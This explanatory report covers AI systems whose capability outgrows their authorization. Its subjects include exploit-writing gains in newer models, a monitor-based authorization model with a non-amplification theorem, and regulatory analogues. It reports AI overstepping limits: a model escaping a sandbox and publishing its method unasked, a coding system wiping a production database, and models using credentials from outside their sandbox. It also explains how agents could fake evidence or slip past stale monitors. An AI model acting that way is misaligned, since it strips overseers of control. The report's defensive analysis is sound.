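# When an AI system's capability outgrows its authorization: narrowing, partitioning and routing through safer interfaces

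## What does it mean for an AI system's capability to outgrow its authorization?

People approve an AI system based on an assessment of what it can do at the time. A developer tests a model before releasing it, for example, and a company tries the model on its own work before buying it. The system's capability outgrows its authorization when it can do more than the assessment found but the approval hasn't changed. Someone then has to decide whether the approval still holds and, if not, what to do about the system.

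Suppose a software company approved Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, as a coding assistant in early 2026. The company's security staff had reason not to worry much about the model writing exploits, which are working programs that use a flaw in software to take control of it. Anthropic had tested this by giving Opus 4.6 flaws the model had already found in the Firefox browser and asking it to read and write a file on the target machine, as a real attacker would. Anthropic reported that several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers reran the experiment on a newer general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, they got 181.

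Anthropic had not explicitly trained the newer model for this. Carlini and colleagues say the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which help the model exploit flaws as well as patch them. That is awkward for a company that only wants a good coding assistant, because a better assistant is also a more capable attacker. If the company had been able to switch its assistant to the new model, the wording of its approval would not have needed to change.

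### Capability, affordance and authority

In this report, capability is what a system can do when competently prompted and equipped, whether or not anyone permits it. An affordance is an action that the system's current tools make possible, such as editing a file or calling a web service. Authority is the set of effects on the outside world that the surrounding system actually lets the AI system produce. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, draw the same distinctions for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through tools), but call capability "competence". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses the terms differently, counting a system's components and design as affordances and executing code as a capability.

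Capability, affordances and authority can each grow while the other two stay the same. If the company puts the newer model behind the same tools and permissions, only capability has grown. If it keeps Opus 4.6 and adds a command for deploying software, but the production server still rejects the assistant's credentials, the assistant has a new affordance but no new authority. If an administrator later gives those credentials deployment rights, authority grows with the model and its tools unchanged. Only this last change lets the assistant alter the live product, and Zhang and Zhang argue that greater competence does not by itself justify allowing greater effects.

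The authorized envelope is the range of capabilities, uses, users and effects that an authorization assumed or allowed. For the coding assistant, it might be software development by the company's own engineers, with changes confined to the company's repositories. Someone probably wrote those limits down, but probably not the assumption that the assistant could hardly ever produce a working exploit. The new model breaks that unwritten assumption.

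An envelope can also stop fitting a system that has not changed at all. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose evaluators assumed ordinary market conditions. A severe disruption removes the grounds for letting it trade alone, though its model, strategy and credentials are the same as the day before. (Formal rules for when a grant survives a change are the subject of the next section.)

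### Whose authorization?

At least four kinds of decision can go out of date in this way, and they depend on one another. The first is the developer's decision about release. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's skill at exploits as one of the main reasons for this restriction.

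Regulators can authorize a system in advance, as they do with aircraft. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes a similar draft scheme for robots, in which each grant covers one robot, one class of task and one site. The powers governments have used or acquired over general-purpose models look more like powers to interrupt. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes two. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk and, if necessary, restrict its availability. In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched that month. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards.

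A customer's contract is narrower. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation to an agent as a contractual relationship that should specify who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. The purpose clause is the weak point in the coding case, because "software development" arguably includes attacking one's own product to test it. A contract with that wording might cover the new skill even if neither party had considered it.

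The last kind is the grant a single user makes to an agent. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), such a grant should name the resource, the permitted operation, any limits on values, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass the permission on, and which steps need approval. Real grants are often looser. In Zhang and Zhang's example, a user lets a coding agent diagnose a failing test. The agent then replaces a local test routine with one that uses the network, or hands the next phase to a second agent that publishes releases. If the session's permissions persist, the changed system inherits them, even though the user evaluated only the original system.

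### Where the growth comes from

Capability most visibly outgrows authorization when a new model generation arrives. Besides the Firefox test, Anthropic runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched programs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend as well, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though it is unclear whether they mark a new trend or a single jump. Either way,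 an assessment even a few months old doesn't reliably show what a new model can do.

Further training can do the same within a single product name. The first Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and could not finish a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. About a month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a saved state of the model), which completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. An approval for "Claude Mythos Preview" would appear to cover both checkpoints.

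An unchanged model achieves more when it is given more computation at the time of use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests, run with the security firm Irregular, in which models had far larger budgets of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) than evaluators usually allow. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at that limit cost around $10, so almost anyone could afford the extra ability. AISI adds that its samples were small and covered only cyber tasks, and that other evaluators' results suggest the effect may not hold for all software engineering. Prompting also affects what a model achieves. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation group METR on certain agentic tasks, in which the method of drawing out a model's abilities made more difference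 than the version of the model.

An AI system's capability also depends on its tools and memory. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had found earlier AI bug reports too full of false alarms to use at scale. It then built a harness that let the model write and run tests to check for suspected bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that even Opus 4.6 then found many unknown flaws that required complex reasoning. Riegler and colleagues measured a harness's contribution more directly, on a program in which they had planted nine weaknesses. A very small model inside a full pipeline found all nine. Without the handcrafted parts of the pipeline, the same model triggered a confirming crash for none of them and pointed to the right line of source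 code for two. This was one artificial target, but the result makes it hard to attribute capability to the model alone.

Tools also combine in ways their installers may not foresee. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web, with a filter that checks only the email. The agent can leak confidential records by putting them in a web address that the browser then requests. Memory adds a delayed risk, because an agent that saves untrusted text as a standing rule will act on it in later tasks.

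Sometimes people discover that a system has had a capability all along. The export-control episode seems to have begun this way. Riegler and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, the trigger was a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to answer as if its safeguards were absent) that amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic also disputed how much the finding revealed, arguing that other public models could find the same simple flaws without a jailbreak.

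A developer chooses when to train a new generation, when to train an existing model further, and which tools and memory to build into its own products. It does not choose what a new generation turns out to be good at, what harnesses outsiders build, or when someone finds the right prompt. It can cap what customers spend on computation, but customers decide how much to spend within that cap. The developer can test a planned change before launch, though testing can miss things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before wide internal use as an agent, and that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use.

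### Five responses

Once Anthropic, or the company with the coding assistant, knows that the newer model can write exploits, it has five broad options.

- Freezing means stopping a system's training, release or use until someone has reassessed it. Anthropic would switch the model off for everyone, as it did in June 2026, and bring it back once it had an answer to the problem, which that time included a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.
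- Unrestricted continuation means carrying on under the old authorization with no new limit. Every customer who had approved Opus 4.6 as a coding assistant would receive the exploit-writing model on the same terms.
- Narrowing means reducing what the model can do, or what it is permitted to do, until it fits the envelope again. Anthropic could try to train the exploit skill out of the model, or the company could cut the assistant's network access and leave it editing files.
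- Partitioning means dividing one system's capabilities so that different users or deployments get different parts. Anthropic does this with Fable, which is open to all users, and Mythos, which is the same underlying model under lighter safeguards for organizations that it has vetted.
- Interface routing means passing requests or actions through a layer that can allow them, withhold them or send them to a safer handler. A Fable 5 user who asks for an exploit gets a reply from the less capable Opus 4.8, a fallback that came into play in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

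These options combine. Fable and Mythos are a partition, and routing is how Anthropic keeps the public on its own side of it.

### Misuse and unauthorized conduct

The responses must address two dangers. One is misuse, in which a person uses the capability to cause harm and the system complies. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find remotely exploitable flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The engineers meant no harm, but a criminal with as little training could have made the same request.

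Unauthorized conduct occurs when a system acts outside its instructions, which can happen without a malicious user. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* recounts a test in which a simulated user told an early version of Mythos to try to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model escaped as instructed, but then published its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

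The two dangers need not rise together, since unauthorized conduct depends on how a system tends to behave as well as what it can do. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for security engineering, yet it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop is encouraging, but Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic concedes makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

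A measure against one danger can be useless against the other. A classifier that screens users' requests for malicious intent won't flag "fix this failing test", even if the agent then picks up credentials it was never meant to have. Anthropic learns very little about the model from vetting customers. Removing the coding assistant's network access may contain the assistant, but a malicious engineer can still copy an exploit it writes off the screen and run it somewhere else.

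## When does an old authorization stop covering a changed system?

A company that has approved a coding assistant needs a rule for when the approval lapses. If the approval is tied to the exact state of the system, the assistant loses its permissions every time it saves a note, whereas if it is tied to the user's session, the permissions survive any change, even a change of model. In July 2026 Zhang and Zhang proposed a rule between these extremes for the grants that users make to agents. Their paper is theoretical, and they have not measured how often such grants become outdated in real products. But the rule is precise enough to compute what an agent may still do, given a grant and a series of changes.

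### The ceiling, the active authority and the envelope

Suppose an agent is allowed to read, edit and test the code in one repository. It might later need to push its work (upload it to a shared copy of the code), and the user is willing to let it push to a single branch (a separate line of work) when that need arises.

In the model, the user's grant sets three things. The effect ceiling, B, is the set of all protected effects the agent could ever produce under the grant. Protected effects are effects on the outside world that a monitor controls, such as changing a file or sending data over a network. In this example, B is {read, edit, test, push to the branch}. The active authority, P, is the part of B the agent can currently use, and it starts as {read, edit, test}. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change after which the grant still applies. Here the user lists new tools and new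 task phases, but not replacement of the AI model.

A monitor outside the agent's control enforces the grant. When circumstances change, the runtime (the software that runs the agent) can propose a new active authority, and the monitor keeps only the part of the proposal that also lies in the ceiling:

P = P(proposed) ∩ B

Only the user can change B, by issuing a new grant.

The monitor separately checks the envelope, which lists the acceptable changes. It labels every relevant change since the grant began, and if any label is missing from the envelope, it suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the active authority is still well inside the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang insist on separate checks because each catches problems the other misses. A new tool can be in the envelope and still require more authority than the ceiling allows. Switching to another company's model can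 leave the agent's effects unchanged, even though the user never approved that model.

### Why authority falls freely and rises only on evidence

The monitor accepts any proposal to shrink the active authority, since a smaller set of permissions cannot take the agent past the ceiling. Every other proposal needs the kind of evidence that the grant specifies. This includes a proposal to swap one permission for another, because the agent did not have the new permission before.

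A grant might depend on evidence such as passing tests, a low error rate or a reviewer's signature. The agent can often produce the test results and error rates itself. For example, a coding agent taken over by a malicious web page can write trivial tests, pass them and so qualify for permission to push. Even genuine results, which show that the agent writes good code, are weak evidence that it can resist malicious instructions hidden in a file.

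For this reason, no evidence that arises during the session can raise the ceiling, B. Even if an attacker corrupts all the evidence, the active authority rises only to B, which the user has already accepted as the worst case and must treat as a real possibility. When the agent can manufacture all the evidence, withholding push permission until the tests pass makes an accident less likely but doesn't protect against an attacker. A firm limit below B needs at least one condition that the agent cannot bring about, such as a human signature, an outside evaluation or a calendar date.

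Zhang and Zhang apply this to "earned autonomy", the common practice of giving an agent more freedom as its record improves. They don't object to the practice beneath a fixed limit, but some schemes let a good record remove even the last limit. If the agent can produce that record through its own conduct, the security guarantee is only as strong as it would be at the highest stage the agent can reach, even while the agent is still at the lowest.

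An agent's permissions also tend to grow over a session, because evidence accumulates and nothing in the basic model revokes a permission once the agent has earned it. Zhang and Zhang therefore suggest that the runtime drop any permission the agent has not used for a set number of steps. This reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes but does not improve the worst case, because the agent can earn the permission again in the same way.

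### The non-amplification theorem

The main result is that changes to an agent cannot push its effects past what users granted. It rests on four assumptions:

- Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
- An action never produces effects beyond those that the monitor verified when the agent requested it.
- Every active authority, including any that the agent delegates to another agent, lies within a ceiling that a user issued.
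- The agent cannot modify the monitor.

If all four hold, every protected effect belongs to at least one ceiling that a user issued, however often the agent changes.

The proof takes one line. Write Eff(S, a) for the effects that an action a really produces when the system is in state S, and Req(a) for the effects that the monitor verified in the request. For any action that the monitor admits,

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

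where ⊆ means "is contained in". The first step is the second assumption. The middle step holds because the monitor admits an action only if its requested effects lie within the active authority. The last step holds because the monitor cuts every proposal down to B. Since every protected effect passes through the monitor, the chain covers all of them, and the third assumption extends it to delegated authority.

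The proof is this short because it assumes a lot, and its second assumption is hard to satisfy. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which it fails. An agent's harness reloads its settings without notifying the monitor, which gives the agent a network tool. The agent then runs the tests, which its grant permits, but routes the output to an outside server. The monitor allows the request to run tests because it is applying its rules correctly to an outdated description of the agent, and the agent can repeat this without limit. Zhang and Zhang conclude that the first thing to measure in real products is whether the monitor detects changes at all. Often it may not, since a provider can alter a hosted model without telling its customers.

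Zhang and Zhang also leave open a problem they call compositional drift. The envelope might permit the agent to add a software library and to edit a settings file. Each change is harmless alone, but together they might open a path to the network. Before every action, a cautious monitor would recompute what the agent can reach. Once the agent can run arbitrary programs, nobody can compute this exactly, so the monitor has to overestimate and will sometimes block harmless work.

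### Three changes to one agent

Now suppose the coding agent acquires a network tool. New tools are on the envelope's list, so the grant remains valid. The runtime proposes {read, edit, test, send}, where "send" means sending data over the network. Sending is not in B, so the active authority remains {read, edit, test}, and the agent cannot use the tool whatever evidence it presents. If the tool has replaced the local test routine, and every way of running the tests now reports to a remote server, the agent cannot finish the job until the user issues a grant with a higher ceiling.

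The work then enters its deployment phase, in which the agent has to push the finished code. The model and tools are the same, but the task now requires a new effect. The envelope lists phase changes, so the grant again remains valid. The runtime proposes {read, edit, test, push}. Pushing to the branch is within the ceiling B, but it expands the active authority and therefore needs evidence. Suppose the grant requires passing tests and a senior engineer's signature. The active authority stays at {read, edit, test} until both are provided, then becomes {read, edit, test, push}, which equals B. The agent can then push only to that branch, and it still cannot release anything to customers.

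Finally, the provider replaces the model. The envelope does not list this change, so the monitor suspends the grant, and the agent cannot push or even read a file. The grant stays suspended even if the new model needs nothing new, or if the runtime can limit the active authority to reading. The effects have not grown, but the user approved a different model. Restoring the old model would not revive the grant, because the monitor checks every change since the grant began. The user has to issue a new grant, presumably after trying out the new model.

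A user who finds this too strict can add upgrades from the same provider to the envelope. The grant would then survive the replacement, with only the ceiling limiting the new model. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for setting the ceiling. The theorem guarantees little if it is too high, and the agent keeps stopping for permission if it is too low. They suggest replaying tasks under controlled changes and recording how often old grants persist, actions escape their original limits, harmless changes cause suspensions, and users have to reauthorize. Without such a study, it is hard to know how strict an envelope people would tolerate.

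### Which changes to watch

Zhang and Zhang sort the changes a monitor should look for into six overlapping classes. A change in one of these classes does not automatically end an authorization.

| Class of change | Example | Why the old grant may be stale | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, instruction or stored memory | Whatever selects the agent's actions has changed | Reassess the agent; continue only if the envelope covers the change |
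| Tools and access (the paper's "capability") | A network tool, a new credential, wider access to files | The agent may be able to reach new effects | Recompute the active authority; reduce it or ask for a new grant |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent | An agent that the user never evaluated may inherit authority | Give the sub-agent only what its subtask needs |
| Task or phase | From testing to release, or from drafting an email to sending it | The next action may be harder to reverse | Require an explicit check between phases |
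| Trust context | The agent saves a web page or tool output as a lasting rule | An outsider's text may now steer the agent | Track where the text came from; restrict what the agent may save |
| Enforcement | A weaker sandbox, approval rule or log | The safeguard behind the original grant may be gone | Block protected actions; allow changes only from outside the agent |

Many existing controls cover only part of this list. Some systems cancel a permission whenever the agent's tools change, which would catch the network tool in the example but miss the deployment phase and the new model. Asking the user to confirm every action misses far fewer changes, but users get tired of the prompts.

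The list misses a case that matters for general-purpose models. When someone finds a jailbreak that brings out a skill the model already had, the agent has not changed in any of the six ways, so the monitor has nothing to label and the grant continues as before. The user has to learn about the discovery another way, such as through the evaluations in the next section.

### How regulators treat changed products

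Licensing authorities face the same problem with products that change after approval. The EU AI Act matches its requirements to the risk of each use and reserves the stricter ones for certain "high-risk" systems, as the think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. The provider of a high-risk system must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. The Act's *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

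According to the Act's *Recital 128* (2024), a system with such a modification, such as a change of operating system or software architecture, counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. The recital makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined the changes in their algorithm and performance in advance and assessed them during the conformity assessment. Providers have little experience with these rules so far because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

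The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device get future changes approved along with the device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. Once the agency has reviewed the plan with the device, the maker can make the planned changes without a new marketing submission for each one. For instance, the maker of software that detects tumours on scans might plan to retrain it on images from a second brand of scanner and release the update only if it misses no more tumours than before.

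Some modifications still require a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point to a flowchart in the FDA's guidance for deciding which ones do. The guidance is a set of recommendations, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that its guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

The US rule for nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.59, does not ask for a list of changes in advance. It starts from the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the facility and evaluates possible accidents. The text in force in July 2026, as given in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets the licensee make a change without a licence amendment only if the technical specifications in its licence can stay as they are and the change meets none of eight criteria. A licensee needs an amendment if the change would:

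- more than minimally increase the frequency or the consequences of an accident that the report evaluates (two criteria);
- more than minimally increase the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety (two criteria);
- make possible an accident of a different type, or a malfunction with a different result, from any in the report (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds back radioactive material;
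- depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes.

The licensee applies these criteria itself. It must keep a written evaluation explaining why it needed no amendment and send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary of its changes at least every 24 months. The licensee cannot rewrite the criteria or the technical specifications, so they play a role similar to B, even though the self-evaluation resembles an agent supplying its own evidence.

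The criteria may soon loosen. In July 2026 the commission proposed two amendments in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The first would let a licensee use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase in frequency or likelihood is no more than minimal. The second would let a licensee change its evaluation methods without prior review if it ran an acceptable programme for checking its models. Comments closed on 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The chairman expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (POWER, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

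### How well do these rules fit general-purpose models?

The FDA's plans and the EU's exception for planned changes resemble a transition envelope, because someone writes down the acceptable changes beforehand. The nuclear rule is closer to an effect ceiling, because it limits the consequences of changes without listing which ones are allowed. The regulators' experience therefore lends some support to both ideas in Zhang and Zhang's model. But it comes from products whose makers can list the changes or at least bound their effects. The coding company's switch from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to do either with a general-purpose model.

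The EU's test would probably not apply to the switch, since a coding assistant is unlikely to count as a high-risk system. Even if the test applied, the assistant's purpose would still be software development, so the new skill at exploits would make a legal difference only if the provider found that the switch affected compliance.

A change control plan written for "a model that codes better" could easily have missed Mythos Preview's skill at exploits, because that skill was a by-product of general improvement. The company could avoid this problem by specifying a test instead of a change. For example, it might accept any new model that produces fewer than ten working exploits on the Firefox test. Mythos Preview, which produced 181, would have failed. Developers' capability thresholds rest on a similar idea, but this approach works only for dangers that someone has already thought to test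 for.

The nuclear criteria would work better, at least in theory. The rise in working exploits between the two models is more than minimal on any reading, but someone has to run the test to find it. The criterion about accidents of a different type is harder to apply. Engineers can make a fairly complete list of the ways a reactor can fail because it does one job, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so nobody has a complete list of accidents to compare a new one with.

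The pace of AI progress is another difficulty. A nuclear licensee may go 24 months between reports, and at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, cyber capabilities would double about five times in that period. A model's developer also shares control with outsiders and customers, whereas a reactor's licensee decides what happens to the plant. Finally, all these rules apply only when the product changes, so another rule, such as a duty to report incidents, would have to cover a newly discovered jailbreak in an unchanged model.

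AI developers could still borrow the nuclear criterion on evaluation methods. A developer that changes its method for each new model can mask growth in capability, for example by giving the model fewer tokens or a simpler harness. Under the nuclear rule, changing an element of the method triggers a review unless the results are conservative or essentially the same. The 2026 proposal would relax this criterion for licensees with an approved checking programme. That may be sensible for reactors, because engineers have had decades to compare their models with real plants. Evaluators of AI systems still disagree about how much computation to allow in a test, so they have less reason to leave the choice of method to the developer.

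### Harm through information

Zhang and Zhang's theorem applies to effects one at a time, but information can leak through a combination of them. An agent might read a password under one permission and send an innocent-looking message under another. Each effect is within its ceiling, but the message may give away the password. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge this and say that confidentiality requires additional machinery to track where information goes.

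A larger omission is misuse by the user. In the paper's threat model, the attacker controls web pages, tools and memories, while the user sets the ceiling and relies on it for protection. But a malicious engineer can copy an attack off the screen and carry it out by hand, so the assistant needs only permission to read. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview makes the assistant's answers far more dangerous without changing P or B. The envelope could suspend the grant when the model changes, but an engineer who issued the first grant can issue another.

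One could try to extend the model by treating "showing a user a working exploit" as a protected effect and leaving it out of B. The monitor would then have to determine correctly whether each answer contains a working exploit before the user sees it, or the first step of the proof fails. That takes judgement, unlike checking the name of a branch, and code that helps an attacker may also help the engineer who has to fix the flaw. A safety classifier could do the checking, but it will sometimes be wrong, and each exploit it misses is an effect outside the ceiling.

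## How do developers find out that a limit has been passed?

These rules help only if someone notices that a model can do more than before. The largest AI developers check for this by testing their models against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. They set thresholds only for a few extreme dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A coding assistant could therefore get better at evading one company's access rules without reaching any threshold.

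### From a threat to a safeguard

A threshold begins with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. In OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks, an attacker who can find and exploit flaws in almost any software uses that ability to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. OpenAI then sets the threshold by describing what a model would have to be able to do to make this a real danger.

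OpenAI checks indirectly whether a model fits the description, because a direct check would mean letting the model attack real power stations. It runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can add "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence, judges how far to trust the tests, and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

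OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level, meaning one that significantly worsens existing dangers. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, so OpenAI can't leave the tests for Critical until launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, accordingly starts with sandboxes during research and only then moves on to internal and public use.

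OpenAI also has to retest an existing model if it changes how people can use the model and the old reports no longer fit, for instance by letting customers train the model further or by publishing its weights (its trained parameters). It also has to retest after a minor update that brings an unexpectedly large gain. The commitment is vaguer for improvements that outsiders make, such as a better harness. OpenAI says it watches for new techniques and reassesses its tests as needed.

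### The wording of three thresholds

Under OpenAI's framework, a model equipped with tools reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" with no human intervention, and can do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protection against attack.
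- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But in September it restated both conditions and applied them to its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, gives their wording as of April. A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". In April, a model reached CB-2,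 the threshold for novel weapons, if it could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to cause damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

The phrase "significantly help" turned out to be too loose. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help, because they make almost any team more productive. It said it had meant a major step-change, like the one attackers would get from continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic says it revised the threshold in version 3.3 of the policy, in May, to track the threat better. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that follows changes in companies' terms, paraphrases the new standard as requiring that a model be able to stand in for world-leading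 specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 still depended on whether the model could replace such specialists.

ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic calls the revision a clarification. That description seems fair, since Anthropic had explained in April how it read the old text. Still, a company that writes its own thresholds could raise one just as its models approach it, and outsiders would have only the company's explanation for the change.

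### Acting on what the tests cannot exclude

A developer can wait for proof that a model has passed a threshold, or it can act as soon as it is unable to show that the model hasn't. OpenAI did the second in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Its framework also requires it to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. OpenAI had earlier gone further for the High level in cybersecurity, planning as though each new model could reach it.

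Anthropic finds it hard to be confident whether a model passes its CB-1 threshold, but it applies the safeguards to Mythos Preview anyway, including classifiers that block dangerous answers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic has committed to these protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do.

Developers can have good reason to act before they are sure that a model has a dangerous capability, because safeguards may cost much less than the harm they prevent. Suppose extra safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm if the model has the capability. They are worth having whenever the chance that it does exceeds 1%. A more expensive response needs stronger evidence. If only a $20 million freeze would prevent the harm, the chance would have to exceed 20%. Developers who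 cannot rule out the capability therefore have good reason to monitor and isolate the model, but less reason to switch it off.

The rule also gives developers a reason to test well. If they had to act only when tests proved that a model had a capability, poor tests would benefit them by rarely proving anything. Under the rule, they must act unless they can rule the capability out, which a poor test can't do.

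This works only while some test can still separate safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reaches the top of many of its objectively scored tests, so the company has to rely on trends across models, which it describes as noisy, and the impressions of its own staff, which it describes as subjective. If every new model gets top marks, a developer following the rule strictly would have to treat them all as dangerous, including the safe ones.

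### How OpenAI came to classify Astra as Critical

OpenAI reached its preliminary finding about Astra on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, reports significant advances in cybersecurity and agentic coding but gives no scores. OpenAI had placed Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. After the finding about Astra, it tightened the isolation of the model's tests, restricted its access to networks and tools, monitored all its agentic work, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements.

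Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that this was not yet a classification. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold.

OpenAI announced the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which gave more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws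 during the test and used them in an attack.

Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

These results fit the first condition for Critical better than the second, but they don't quite match its wording. The threshold requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and the expert examples cover one browser and one operating system. It also requires no human intervention, and OpenAI describes Astra as working without a person guiding each step, which is a looser standard. The unpublished evidence may well fill these gaps. The gaps would hardly matter if the claim were only that OpenAI cannot rule the capability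 out, but the September claim is that Astra has it.

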